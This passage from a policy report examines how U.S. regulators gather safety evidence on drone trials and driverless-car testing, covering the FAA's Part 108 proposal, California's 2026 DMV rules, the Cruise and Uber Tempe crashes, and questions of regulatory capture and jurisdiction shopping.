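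The FAA accepted all seven of the auditors' recommendations and planned to carry them out by May 31, 2026. The recommendations included putting BVLOS flight data in a single searchable collection, improving how the data is checked, and explaining to participants how the agency uses what they send. The FAA also said it was acquiring software to transfer the data automatically.

### The proposed rule, Part 108

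The FAA intends to replace most of these individual permissions with a general rule called Part 108. Its advisory committee delivered a report in March 2022, but the agency missed the September 2024 deadline set by Congress. Robbins, of the drone industry association AUVSI, complained to Congress 39 months after the report that there was still no draft. A presidential order in June 2025 gave the FAA 30 days, and it published the proposal on August 7.

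The FAA argued that approving operations one at a time was cumbersome and that a general rule would allow much wider use of drones in farming, manufacturing and deliveries. Its administrator, Bryan Bedford, also made a safety argument. Flying's *Breaking Down the BVLOS Drone Proposal* quotes him describing the existing situation as "a little bit of the Wild West" and saying it would be better to set a common standard, make sure drones met it, and then monitor them.

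The clearest official claim that the trials shaped the rule came a year later, when the Department of Transportation's *Trump’s Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy Announces Major Expansion of FAA BEYOND* (2026) said that BEYOND's first phase had produced "critical real-world operational and safety data" that informed the rule. The announcement gave no example of a provision that the data had changed, so the claim is hard to check.

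The proposed right-of-way provision shows what kind of evidence the FAA needed. A crewed aircraft without equipment that broadcasts its position would have to give way to a BVLOS drone in some circumstances (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*). This would not apply near airports, in the busiest controlled airspace or over the most densely populated areas.

To judge this provision, a regulator would want to know how often drones meet aircraft that are not broadcasting, how often the drones detect them, how close the two come, and whether the aircraft's pilot could see a small drone in time to avoid it. BEYOND's encounter records could help answer the first three questions, at least for drones with suitable sensors. But a drone cannot record an aircraft it fails to detect, so the worst failures would be missing unless someone compared the records with radar or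 another independent source.

The FAA reopened public comment on these provisions in January 2026. The GAO later reported gaps in the FAA's planning for how drones and crewed aircraft would communicate and avoid collisions. The final rule went to the White House for review on July 10 and was still there on December 3, four days before the legal deadline for issuing it.

The final rule will also affect how much flight data the FAA receives. Operators now submit flight reports as a condition of taking part in a program or holding an individual permission. Once they no longer need that permission, the FAA can count on regular reports only if the rule itself requires them.

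### Industry influence

Drone companies supplied the flights and, through the advisory committee, helped shape the FAA's thinking about the rule. They also stand to gain from the rule, because its right-of-way provision would shift some of the burden of avoiding collisions from drone operators to private pilots. That provision is a reasonable place to look for regulatory capture.

The evidence does not meet Carpenter and Moss's standard, because it does not show that the provision is worse for the public than the alternatives or that industry pressure explains it. The FAA's request for more comments suggests that the provision's opponents had some influence too. The shorter list of reports is another possible sign of capture, since it saves companies work. The FAA attributed that change to its own discretion and to the small number of reports it was receiving, and there is no evidence that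 companies lobbied for it.

Companies in BEYOND had little opportunity for jurisdiction shopping within the United States. They could choose a partner in Kansas or North Carolina, but they needed the FAA's permission to fly beyond the pilot's sight in either state.

### BEYOND's second phase

Congress extended BEYOND in 2024, and Unmanned Airspace dates the second phase from 2025. The Department of Transportation announced the launch of that phase on August 27, 2026, and said the FAA would add up to eight lead participants, doubling the program. The expansion responds to the audit's criticism that two participants had dominated the first phase and that the FAA had no way to replace those that left.

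The auditors had also asked the FAA to revise BEYOND's performance measures for the new phase, but the announcement did not include any. Targets for hours flown without an observer and for complete records of encounters with other aircraft would produce more of the evidence that the first phase lacked. A target for the number of approvals or total flights would instead reward participants for repeating easy operations with an observer.

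## California's testing permits for driverless cars

No federal agency has the power over driverless cars that the FAA has over drone flights. Federal rules govern a car's design, while the states decide who may drive on their roads. Each state can therefore set its own terms for tests, and California's are among the most detailed. Test cars operated by permit holders covered more than 9 million miles there in the year to November 2025, nearly half of them without a driver, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), a background paper for legislators.

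### The permit ladder

The state legislature opened public roads to testing in 2012, provided a driver sat behind the wheel. The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issued detailed rules two years later. A company had to register every test car and driver, put its drivers through a defensive driving course, and carry $5 million of insurance, as Autoblog (2014) reported. The permit cost $150 a year for ten cars and twenty drivers.

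A second set of rules took effect in April 2018 (PropertyCasualty360, 2018). Companies could now apply to test with nobody in the driver's seat, or for a deployment permit, which lets the public use their cars. To test without a driver, a company had to define the roads and conditions the car could handle, maintain a link to a remote operator, and give the police a plan for dealing with the car. Waymo received the first driverless testing permit that October, according to Automotive Fleet's *California Approves Waymo's Autonomous Vehicle Testing* (2018).

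Few companies have progressed from testing with a driver to deploying without one. As of June 2026, 36 held a permit to test with a driver, down from a peak of 58. Only six had ever received a permit for driverless testing, and three for driverless deployment.

A company that wants to run a taxi service also needs a permit from the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which regulates passenger carriers. The DMV decides whether and where the cars may drive, and the CPUC decides whether the company may charge for rides. The CPUC's *Draft Resolution TL-19144* addresses Waymo's application to charge for driverless rides in San Francisco. Waymo proposed to operate under the conditions the DMV had already approved, which included rain, fog, any hour of the day and roads with speed limits of up to 65 miles per hour. San Francisco issued neither permit, so city officials who objected had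 to raise their objections with the state.

### Disengagement reports

From 2014, companies with testing permits had to report once a year how many miles their cars had driven themselves and how often the automated driving had disengaged. A disengagement counted if the technology failed or if safety required the test driver to take control at once. Companies also described where and why each disengagement happened.

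Miles driven per disengagement is an unreliable score for ranking companies, because it depends on where they test and how they instruct their drivers. If one company has 10 disengagements in 100,000 miles on quiet suburban roads and another has 100 in the same distance downtown, the first company's score is ten times better, but its car may be no safer. A company that tells its drivers to take over at the first doubt protects the public better during the test, but gets a worse score than it would on the same routes with less cautious instructions.

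A company could therefore improve its score without improving its car, by moving to easier roads, telling its drivers to wait longer before taking over, or deciding that fewer takeovers had been necessary for safety. The definition left room for that last choice, and the DMV was not consistent about it. The department described the old duty in its *Final Statement of Reasons* for the 2026 rules as covering any deactivation, including routine and precautionary ones, which is much broader than failures and safety takeovers. It also warned in its press release *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California* (2026) that the reports were "not designed for comparative analysis across companies".

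The count also gave a dangerous disengagement the same weight as a trivial one, such as a driver taking the wheel to avoid a pothole. In one dangerous case, in October 2021, a Pony.ai test car hit a road divider and a traffic sign within 2.5 seconds of its automated driving shutting off. Federal investigators found that a tiny rounding discrepancy had triggered the shutdown by producing a false reading that the car was in the wrong place.

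The duty to report ended when a company moved from testing to deployment. This was partly reasonable, since a driverless taxi has nobody on board to take over, but the DMV did not require another measure instead. It also required crash reports only under testing permits, although companies kept sending them and a federal order required similar ones. Meanwhile, the amount of driving grew, and Waymo's cars covered 61.5 million miles in California between 2023 and the third quarter of 2025, more than half of them with passengers.

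One merit of the reports was that anyone could read them. For years they were almost the only routine public record of how far each company had driven and what had gone wrong short of a crash. A reader could also track one company's record over time, as long as its routes and instructions to drivers stayed roughly the same.

Researchers could learn more about danger from the crash reports. The California State Assembly paper cites a study in *Accident Analysis & Prevention*, which found that 58 percent of the automated-vehicle crashes reported to the DMV from 2018 to 2022 were rear-end collisions. One possible cause is unnecessary hard braking. Federal investigators examined such braking at Cruise, Waymo's main rival, and closed the case after the company recalled its software. A car can brake this way without disengaging, so the annual reports would not have included it.

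### The Cruise collision

In August 2023 the CPUC let Cruise, then a subsidiary of General Motors (GM), sell driverless rides in San Francisco around the clock. Within days, Cruise cars had blocked emergency crews, stopped at intersections without moving again and collided with a fire truck. The DMV could suspend or revoke a permit but had no milder penalty, so it asked Cruise to halve its fleet, and Cruise agreed.

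On October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, knocking her into the path of a Cruise car, and fled. The Cruise car struck her and stopped. According to Fortune (2024), it then misclassified the crash as a side impact and tried to pull over with the woman pinned beneath it. It dragged her about 20 feet, severely injuring her.

Cruise briefed the mayor's office, NHTSA, the DMV and other agencies the next day. The fullest account of these meetings is a report by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise (2024) filed with the CPUC. The lawyers reviewed more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 current and former employees and contractors. They found that more than 100 employees had known about the dragging before the meetings, including some who briefed officials. Nobody from Cruise mentioned the dragging in the meetings with the mayor's office, NHTSA or the DMV. Cruise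 planned to play a 45-second video, let it "speak for itself", and answer any questions. In three of the meetings, a bad internet connection probably kept officials from seeing the video clearly or in full.

In the DMV's harsher account, Cruise showed the department a video that ended before the dragging, and the department learned the rest from another government agency. On October 24, the DMV suspended Cruise's permission to operate driverless cars.

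Quinn Emanuel concluded that Cruise had played, or tried to play, the full video. It noted that Cruise sent NHTSA a copy within hours, and that employees discussed the dragging openly with the city's police and fire departments. That makes a company-wide plan to hide the dragging less likely. The firm attributed Cruise's failure to mention the dragging elsewhere to its leaders' fixation on correcting news reports that blamed Cruise for the first impact. But a forensic review could not establish which video the DMV had seen, and the lawyers did not interview any regulators. Smith (2024), writing for Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, added that the firm's clients included Cruise and GM, and that its report covered Cruise's internal discussions at length but none of GM's.

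NHTSA fined Cruise $1.5 million in September 2024 for incomplete reports that omitted the dragging, according to *Cruise fined $500K for submitting a false report*. Cruise later admitted submitting a false report to influence a federal investigation. The U.S. Department of Justice announced a $500,000 criminal fine and a deferred prosecution agreement, under which prosecutors file a charge but don't pursue it while the company meets their terms. The CPUC also opened proceedings over incomplete information, and Cruise offered to settle them. Cruise never regained its driverless permit, and GM stopped funding the taxi service.

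In the October 3 meeting, the DMV depended on a recording that Cruise had chosen and played over its own connection. If the picture froze, officials could not know what they had missed. It is harder for a company to avoid consequences for an incomplete written report, because the report commits it to an account that others can check later. NHTSA received the full video and still had grounds for a penalty, because Cruise's written reports left out the most important fact, the dragging. The DMV was also lucky that another agency knew about it.

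The DMV's 2026 rules for *Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* give it broader powers to get such evidence, including the power to demand camera footage and sensor data after a crash. A company must store at least the 30 seconds of sensor data before a collision in a form that nobody can alter, and keep it for three years. The DMV may also ask for later footage, but the minimum recording does not have to include the time after a collision, which is when Cruise's car made its worst mistake.

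### The rules of April 2026

The DMV published a first draft of its new rules in August 2024 and the final version on April 28, 2026. The rules replaced disengagement reports, which the DMV said "did not provide meaningful safety insights", with several narrower reports.

| Report | Testing with a driver | Testing without a driver | Deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miles driven | Monthly | Monthly | Quarterly |
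| Crashes | On federal deadlines | On federal deadlines | On federal deadlines |
| System failures in which a person took over | Monthly | Not required | Quarterly, if the car relies on a person to take over |
| Immobilizations | Not required | Monthly | Quarterly |
| Hard braking | Monthly | Monthly | Not required |

The biggest improvement is that companies must now report miles and crashes under every type of permit, so the DMV can calculate crash rates for taxi fleets as well as test cars. For crashes, companies submit a copy of the report they file under NHTSA's Standing General Order, and California will keep requiring that report even if the federal government rescinds the order.

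A system failure is a malfunction that keeps the automated driving from working reliably. Companies must report every takeover caused by such a failure, even if a simulation suggests that nothing bad would have happened without it, so they can't reduce the count by leaving those takeovers out. But a car can make a dangerous decision when nothing has broken. The old rule clearly covered a test driver grabbing the wheel because the software had misjudged a cyclist, but under the new rule a company might argue that there was no malfunction.

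An immobilization occurs when a driverless car stops in a traffic lane and cannot continue without a human driver or a recovery crew. The company must report how long the car was stuck and whether it blocked an emergency vehicle or railroad tracks. The DMV used to learn of such stops from news reports and social media. During a power outage in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's cars stopped for two minutes or more 1,593 times, and one city dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold with the company. Many of those stops might not count as immobilizations even now, because the definition may not cover a car that eventually drives on by itself.

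Hard braking means slowing by at least 3 meters per second (about 7 miles per hour) at more than half the acceleration of gravity, on a road with a speed limit of 35 miles per hour or higher. This measure is objective, and the company must also report how the car's software classified the object it braked for, including "no recognized object". But the DMV does not require these reports after deployment, which repeats part of the old mistake. It will lose a useful warning sign just as driving increases.

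The rules for *Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* also require a description of the company's safety case, which the DMV may ask outside experts to review. The DMV can now limit a company's fleet, hours, territory or types of road, or require a person in the car, without suspending the permit. Police officers can issue notices when a driverless car breaks a traffic law. After a traffic stop, the company itself must pass the notice to the DMV. Legislative staff noted that the notices carry no specified penalty.

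Most of the new testing reports became mandatory only 120 days after the rules took effect, so by December 2026 the DMV had at most a few months of data, too little to show whether the new measures predict crashes.

### What 50,000 miles can show

The rules also set minimum testing distances for the first time. A company must drive a car 50,000 miles in automated mode with a test driver before it can apply to test without one, then another 50,000 miles without a driver before deployment. It must drive these miles on the roads and in the conditions in which it intends to operate.

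Suppose a car drives its first 50,000 miles without an injury crash. By the rule of three, the 95 percent upper bound on its injury-crash rate is 3/50,000, or 60 per million miles. American drivers in 2013 had about 0.77 reported injuries per million miles, according to Kalra and Paddock's figures. The two measures differ slightly, because one crash can injure several people, but the bound is still almost 80 times the human figure.

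An average human driver would have about a 96 percent chance of covering 50,000 miles without a reported injury. A car that injured people ten times as often would still have a 68 percent chance. The DMV can therefore learn very little from a pass about whether a car is as safe as an average driver or ten times as dangerous. The test driver weakens the evidence further, because a clean record may be due to that person's quick reactions.

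Driving 50,000 miles is more useful for measuring how often common events happen. If a car brakes hard once every 1,000 miles, it will do so about 50 times over that distance, enough to measure the rate to within roughly 28 percent. The company has to submit these data with its application, and the DMV can ask for more. The threshold is best understood as a minimum amount of material for the DMV to review. The final decision depends on whether the car poses an "unreasonable risk", and the rules set no numerical limit for that.

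Driverless trucks, which California used to ban from its roads, must meet a higher threshold of 500,000 test miles with a driver and another 500,000 without one before deployment. Up to 400,000 of the miles in each stage can be driven outside California, but only if the company submits the same reports it would for tests in the state. This condition makes it harder for a company to test under lighter oversight elsewhere and report only the total mileage.

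### The freeway ban on Waymo

The DMV soon used its power to restrict a permit. On November 5, 2026, three Waymo cars drove into an active construction closure on US 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day a Waymo car tried to get around highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic on Highway 280. Waymo cars had also entered construction zones on May 18, and KQED's *'Hazard to Public Safety'* reports that those incidents had already led to restrictions and corrective measures.

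On November 11 the DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from all California freeways, though they could still use ordinary streets. *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026) reported that the order applied to both Waymo's deployment permit and its driverless testing permit. A DMV spokesman said that the repeated incursions posed "an imminent hazard to public safety", according to the Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). Waymo said that the construction-zone incidents had caused no injuries or collisions.

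The 2026 rules define an imminent hazard as a condition with a substantial likelihood of severe injury if the DMV waits to finish an investigation. The department can then restrict a deployment permit immediately, including by type of road, without the usual 30 days' notice. The DMV very probably used this power for the ban, since the wording of its statement and the form of the ban both match it. In 2023 it could only have asked Waymo to leave the freeways or suspended a permit. To end the ban, Waymo must now show that it has fixed the problem.

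The ban is weaker evidence that the new reports work. A car that drives into a construction zone without hitting anything does not generate a crash report, and it is reported as immobilized only if it gets stuck. Hard braking by a deployed taxi is not reported. However, the DMV can demand information about an incident after a credible report from the public or another agency, or on a public website. Video of the highway patrol incident had circulated widely on social media.

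Waymo's low overall crash rate does not show that the DMV was wrong to act, because an average over millions of miles can hide a fault in an uncommon situation. In this case, the situation involved road workers on foot near fast cars. The DMV's decision also affected passengers outside California, where it has no authority, because Waymo paused freeway trips in Phoenix, Miami and Austin as well (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*).

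### Has the industry captured the regulators?

Legislative staff wrote in June 2026 that the DMV had taken only two actions against driverless-car companies, one against Pony.ai and one against Cruise. The department had no formal penalty short of suspension, which partly explains a low number that might otherwise suggest regulatory capture. It acted firmly in both cases. It took away Pony.ai's permit soon after the 2021 crash, and it required a safety driver when it gave the permit back, even though NHTSA considered the company's software repair sufficient. It later suspended Pony.ai again over a problem involving the company's test drivers.

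San Francisco's experience is more troubling. In January 2023 the county's transportation authority asked the CPUC to reject Waymo's request to operate commercially throughout the city. It cited emergency calls about cars that had stopped in traffic, some for hours, often on downtown streets and bus routes. The authority believed the calls reflected only a fraction of the stops. Seven months later the CPUC let Cruise expand, and problems occurred within days.

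The decision looks poor in hindsight, but Carpenter and Moss's standard also requires evidence that the industry deliberately caused it. A lack of data could also explain the decision. Companies did not have to report these stops to the DMV, so the city had to rely on emergency calls and social media posts. This gap in the reporting rules helped the companies, whether or not anyone intended it to. In 2024 the legislature sided with the city's public safety officials and passed a law that required emergency telephone lines and created the police notices. The DMV's new rules added the immobilization reports.

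Industry influence on the 2026 rules is easier to document, because the DMV explained its changes in writing. Outside commenters had urged it to replace disengagement reports with reports of system failures, which they said would avoid burdensome overreporting. The DMV also dropped a plan to make truck companies list every route they would use, after commenters called it burdensome. Changing the reports saved companies some work, but the result is hard to call regulatory capture, because the old measure was poor and the new rules require more kinds of data, more often, from more companies. The DMV estimated that compliance would cost the industry $5.8 million in the first year and $6.8 million a year after that.

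A change to the safety case is a better candidate for regulatory capture. An earlier draft could have required companies to submit the evidence behind it. After feedback from commenters, the DMV asked only for a description of how the evidence supports the case, because the evidence "may be highly technical and voluminous", according to its *Statement of Reasons for the Second Modified Regulatory Text*. This makes reviewers more likely to accept a company's summary without checking it. But the DMV can still ask for the evidence, and even the weaker requirement is a gain for the public compared with the 2018 rules, since the legislative staff's summary of those rules lists no safety case. The wording also suggests that the DMV may have doubted its ability to review so much material, which would be a problem of capacity rather than capture.

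The companies were pleased with the outcome. California Insider's *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited* reports that the head of their trade association said they had "a clear, workable path to test and deploy". ABC7 News' *Driverless cars can now get citations* quotes similar praise from Aurora, which had been testing its trucks in Texas. Companies could give such praise to a good rule or to one that regulators had shaped to serve the industry.

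People who drive for a living have more reason to object, since the rules open the state's roads to driverless trucks. The DMV predicted that new jobs would offset a gradual loss of driving work. The legislative staff warned of a public backlash if people saw the technology only as a way to replace workers. Better crash data would not settle this dispute, because it is about who bears the losses from automation.

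A company that dislikes California's terms can also leave. Uber took its test cars to Arizona after a dispute with the DMV over permits. In a less well-known case, Pony.ai moved its operations out of the state and now runs its cars in China. This is weak evidence of jurisdiction shopping, because Pony.ai had its permit back before it left and legislative staff did not explain the move.

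## Arizona, Texas and the competition among states for driverless testing

In December 2016, Uber put self-driving Volvos on the streets of San Francisco without a testing permit. It argued that the permit rules did not apply because its cars still needed a person to monitor them. California's DMV disagreed and revoked the registrations of 16 cars. The next day, Uber trucked its cars to Arizona. *Uber’s Self-Driving Cars Are Headed to This State* (Kokalitcheva, 2016) quotes a spokesperson who was "excited to have the support of Governor Ducey".

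Doug Ducey, Arizona's governor, opened the state's roads to driverless cars by executive order in August 2015. Companies could test with or without a person in the car and did not have to apply for permission. The only condition specific to automated driving was that someone, inside or outside the car, had to be able to direct its movement if necessary. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates accidents and recommends changes but cannot make rules, describes the order in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

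Uber's move fits the definition of jurisdiction shopping well. It came the day after California stopped the tests, and Ducey openly used the contrast between the two states. "California may not want you", he said as the cars arrived, according to the Phoenix television station 12 News.

But Uber had already announced a partnership with the University of Arizona in 2015 and had been testing on the state's roads since August 2016. It later accepted California's terms, and by March 2018 it was testing in San Francisco again.

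### Uber and the governor's office

Gizmodo reports that Ducey met a senior Uber executive about a month after taking office, some six months before the executive order. The Guardian's *Arizona governor and Uber kept self-driving program secret, emails reveal* (March 2018) used correspondence between the company and the governor's staff to argue that Ducey had enabled a secret testing program.

The emails are better evidence that Uber and the governor's office were close than that they kept the tests secret. 12 News obtained several dozen of the emails through its own records request and described the relationship as cozy, but noted that the secrecy claim rested largely on one email from August 2016. A spokesman for Ducey called the claim "100 percent false", according to VOA. The governor's office pointed to an August 2016 article in a local newspaper, which mentioned that self-driving cars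 were already on Arizona's roads, and said that the Phoenix police had known about Uber's tests. However, neither Uber nor the governor announced them. Uber said this was because it had been concentrating on launching a pilot program in Pittsburgh, according to Jalopnik's *Arizona's Governor Allowed Uber To Test Autonomous Cars In 2016*.

Carpenter and Moss's standard for capture requires more than friendly contact. Uber clearly tried to win the governor's support, which is evidence of intent, but it is harder to show that Uber changed the policy. *Uber's Self-Driving Vehicle Tests Have Been Suspended by Arizona's Governor* (Korosec, 2018) points out that Ducey already favored light regulation as a way to attract companies and well-paid jobs, so he might have signed the same order without meeting anyone from Uber. Arizona also had no earlier safeguards for driverless testing that the order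 could have repealed, so a critic would have to show that the state would otherwise have adopted some.

### The crash in Tempe

On the night of March 18, 2018, one of Uber's Volvos hit and killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, a suburb of Phoenix. The car was driving itself at about 44 miles per hour, with an Uber operator behind the wheel. The NTSB reconstructed the last seconds before the crash from the car's records.

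| Seconds before impact | Software's classification of the woman | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary, then along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternately vehicle and unknown object | Alternately along the next lane and stationary |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary, then along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
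| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

The sensors detected the woman in time for the car to stop, but the software failed to predict where she would go. Whenever it changed its classification of her, it discarded the record of her earlier positions, so it could not detect that she was moving steadily across the road. The design also did not allow for pedestrians who cross away from a crosswalk.

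Uber's rules for emergency braking then used up most of the remaining time. If avoiding a collision required very hard braking, the software delayed braking for one second, in case the alarm was false or the operator took over. It did not warn the operator when that second began. If the hardest braking Uber allowed could no longer prevent the crash, the software would sound an alert and slow the car gradually, rather than brake hard to make the impact less severe. The alert came 0.2 seconds before impact, and the car hit the woman at 39 miles per hour.

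The Volvo came with its own automatic emergency braking. Uber switched it off during automated driving because Uber's radar and Volvo's could interfere with each other, and the brakes were not designed to prioritize between conflicting commands. When Volvo later simulated the crash with 20 variations in how the woman walked, its system avoided her in 17 and slowed the car to less than 10 miles per hour in the other three. The simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, so the real system might have done worse.

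### The operator and the company

Uber relied on the operator to handle what the software could not. She was streaming a television show on her phone. She looked down toward it for 34 percent of the time the car was moving, and 23 times in the last three minutes. She told investigators she had been using the car's control tablet, but the tablet's records showed she had not touched it. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react and could probably have avoided the pedestrian or reduced the impact.

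The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause of the crash, but it treated that distraction as something Uber should have expected. People are poor at watching a machine that rarely fails, and they get worse as the machine improves. This weakens the human supervision on which most driverless testing depends, because an operator whose car needs help only once in a thousand miles may be less alert than one whose car needs help every ten miles.

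Uber had made the problem worse about five months earlier by cutting the crew of each car from two people to one. The company said a new tablet made the second person's note-taking easy enough for one operator to do both jobs, and that the change let it run more cars. It had cameras facing its operators but seldom reviewed the video. Even so, between April 2017 and February 2018 it caught 18 operators breaking its phone policy, fired nine and retrained the rest. Uber's Tempe center had 254 operators and no dedicated safety manager.

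Operators told investigators that they routinely met pedestrians crossing away from crosswalks, and Uber trained them to watch for this. The company therefore knew about a common hazard that its software was not designed to predict.

Uber's crash record would not have revealed the danger. From September 2016 until the Tempe crash, its cars had 37 crashes and other incidents while driving themselves, and in 33 of them another vehicle hit the Uber car. The fleet had also driven the 11.2-mile Tempe loop about 50,000 times, or roughly 560,000 miles if every trip was complete. Even an incident-free record over that distance would have provided almost no evidence about the risk of a death. A regulator would have learned more by asking what the software did when someone crossed in the middle of a block.

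### What Arizona knew and what it changed

Arizona held no routine safety data on Uber's tests. Its 2015 order did not require any, and a second order, signed 17 days before the crash, required a written statement only from companies testing with nobody in the car. The statement had to declare, among other things, that the cars could come to a safe stop if the automated system failed, but the state had no process for checking whether it was true. Uber always had an operator in the car, so it never had to submit one. Arizona also had an oversight committee for self-driving cars, but as of 2021 it had met only once, in 2016, according to 12 News' *Self-driving car bill approved by Gov. Doug Ducey*.

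The NTSB listed the Arizona Department of Transportation's "insufficient oversight" among the factors that contributed to the crash. It recommended that the state require every company that wanted to test to submit an application with a plan for managing inattentive operators, and have a group of experts review it. At the federal level, NHTSA invited companies to submit safety self-assessments but did not require or evaluate them. Only 16 companies had submitted one, although 62 held testing permits in California. The NTSB urged NHTSA to make the assessments mandatory and judge whether each company's safeguards were adequate. NTSB board member Jennifer Homendy called the lack of regulation "a major failing" by both the federal government and Arizona, according to FreightWaves' *Uber’s “inadequate safety culture” contributed to fatal crash*.

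Rules like California's might not have prevented the death. A disengagement report would not have included a flaw that had not yet forced anyone to take over, and California did not require a second person in the car. The application the NTSB proposed would have been more likely to prevent it, because Uber would have had to explain how it kept its operators alert, but it would have helped only if someone had then checked the video.

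Ducey suspended Uber's tests eight days after the crash. In October 2018 he created an institute to do research and advise on policy. Its leaders came from the state's universities and its commerce and transportation agencies. But when the NTSB finished its report in November 2019, any other company could still test in Arizona just as Uber had.

In 2021 the legislature turned most of the governor's 2018 order into law. The Arizona Legislature's *Operation of autonomous vehicles* now requires a company that runs cars without a driver to give the state the written statement and a plan for how police should deal with the cars. A company testing with a driver needs only a licensed person who can take over. The state may ask for information when it has evidence that a car is probably unsafe, but without routine reports it may not get that evidence until after a crash.

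The Arizona State Senate's *autonomous vehicles; safety; data* (2026), a bill introduced in January, would fill much of this gap for driverless cars. Companies would report their miles, collisions and near misses every quarter. Near misses would include cases where a car and another road user pass through the same spot less than two seconds apart. Cars would also have to record the 30 seconds before a collision and the 30 seconds after it, which would have covered the Cruise dragging. Records from individual collisions would stay confidential, which would limit outside checks. FastDemocracy's *autonomous vehicles; safety; data* (2026) lists a second reading in the Senate on January 28 as the bill's last action.

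Arizona's inaction after 2019 looks more like regulatory capture than its earlier welcome to Uber does. By then an independent federal body had stated what public safety required, and in 2021 the legislature passed a law that omitted those requirements. An industry association praised the law and described a close partnership with the state's transportation department and police. This shows companies liked the law, but not that they caused it. A governor and legislature who wanted the industry's jobs had their own reasons to keep the rules light.

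The crash did not change Arizona's requirements for testing with an operator, but it led to changes in Pennsylvania and at Uber. Pennsylvania, where Uber also tested, had no guidance for such tests before 2018. State officials told the NTSB that the crash strongly influenced the guidance they issued that July, which called for a second person in the car, or extra training for a lone operator, at speeds above 25 miles per hour. Uber went back to two operators, added a camera system that sounded a chime when the driver looked away, and kept Volvo's emergency braking on.

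### Texas, Nevada and Florida

Texas passed a permissive law in 2017. A company could run automated cars if they obeyed traffic and federal law, carried a recording device, and were registered and insured, according to the U.S. Department of Energy's *Automated Vehicle (AV) Testing and Operation Support*. The company had to notify the authorities after an accident. The recording device could help investigators reconstruct a crash, but the state would not know how many miles the cars had driven without crashing.

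In 2025 the Texas legislature added a requirement for state authorization, which took effect in stages. Since May 28, 2026, companies operating automated vehicles commercially have needed an active authorization, according to the Texas Department of Motor Vehicles' *Automated Vehicles Regulatory Program*. The company has to attest, among other things, that its vehicles can obey traffic law, have a recording device and can reach a safe condition if the system fails, according to FOX 26 Houston's *Texas DMV launches authorization system for automated commercial vehicles* (2026). These attestations don't show how the vehicles have performed.

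Texas also lets the public report dangerous vehicles through a complaint process that opened when enforcement began (TxDMV, *Texas Begins Enforcement of Commercial Automated Vehicle Requirements*, 2026). However, the department is unlikely to act unless a vehicle's behavior could cause serious injury or death, according to The Dallas Express. A car that repeatedly stops in traffic might not qualify. Complaints also depend on whether someone sees the behavior and reports it, so they cannot provide a rate of dangerous behavior.

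Nevada was the first state to pass a law on driverless cars, in 2011. Its 2017 law required companies to report, within ten business days, any test crash that injured someone or caused more than $750 in damage. This gave the state a count of harmful crashes but no measure of exposure, such as miles driven. Florida's 2019 law, by contrast, allowed cars to operate with nobody inside and did not create a testing permit or require routine safety reports.

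| State and law | What companies had to give the state |
|---|---|
| Arizona, 2015 order | Nothing specific to automated driving |
| Arizona, 2021 law | For driverless cars, a police plan and a written statement |
| Texas, 2017 law | Notice of an accident |
| Texas, 2025 law | For commercial operation, an application attesting to the vehicles' abilities |
| Nevada, 2017 law | Reports of test crashes above a threshold |
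| Florida, 2019 law | No routine safety reports |

None of these laws gave the state both crashes and miles, so none produced usable safety evidence by itself.

### Do companies go where the rules are lightest?

Companies do not seem to choose where to test mainly by the weight of the rules, since California has the heaviest rules of the three states and has not lost most of its testing. The California State Assembly paper counts 1,352 crashes reported to NHTSA from California, 435 from Arizona and 237 from Texas. California's share, about two-thirds of the total, suggests that a great deal of driving stayed there.

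But crashes are only a rough measure of activity. San Francisco's crowded streets may produce more of them per mile than the wide roads around Phoenix. If California's cars crashed twice as often per mile as Arizona's, the figures would imply about one and a half times as much driving in California, rather than three times. The count also combines crashes from tests and commercial taxi rides, and a company may have different reasons for choosing where to test and where to carry passengers. Mileage would be a better measure, but Arizona and Texas don't require companies to report it, so it is hard to tell how many companies their light rules attracted, if any.

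The fall in the number of companies with a California testing permit could mean that companies are choosing states with looser rules, but some developers shut down or sold their businesses, as Uber did. The number of permits also does not measure how much their holders drive. California's new rules of April 2026 cannot explain the decline, because it came before them.

Companies have other reasons to choose a location. Uber did not test in heavy rain or on accumulated snow, so a desert city gave it more usable days. But it also tested in Toronto, San Francisco and Pittsburgh, where its self-driving unit was based despite the winters, so it was probably looking for more than light rules and good weather. Many developers have their engineers in California, and a taxi company needs a city with plenty of passengers. Waymo operates in both California and Arizona and publishes safety figures for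 its cities, which a company trying to escape scrutiny would be unlikely to do.

Some companies seek out oversight. Pennsylvania did not require a permit in 2019, but all six developers testing there had applied for one. The state asked each for more information before approving its application. Officials told the NTSB that companies valued the permit as a stamp of approval. These applications do not show that companies would welcome mandatory rules as strict as California's, since a voluntary permit is attractive partly because a company can ignore it if the terms become too demanding.

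Heavy trucks are the clearest case of a state's rules affecting where companies test. Developers could not test driverless trucks on California's roads until 2026, and Aurora tested in Texas. But a ban gives a company no choice, so this is weak evidence that a company would move merely to avoid filing reports. Texas also has long freight routes and customers for them, which could also explain Aurora's choice.

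The NTSB noted in 2019 that no comprehensive study had measured how well state testing rules worked. Researchers could study how these rules affect where companies test, because California and Texas both began applying new requirements in spring 2026. They could compare each company's mileage in the two states before and after the changes, adjusting for fleets that were already growing and for California's decision to admit trucks. California now collects the mileage, but researchers would have to ask the companies for the Texas figures.

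## Federal data programs for automated vehicles, voluntary and mandatory

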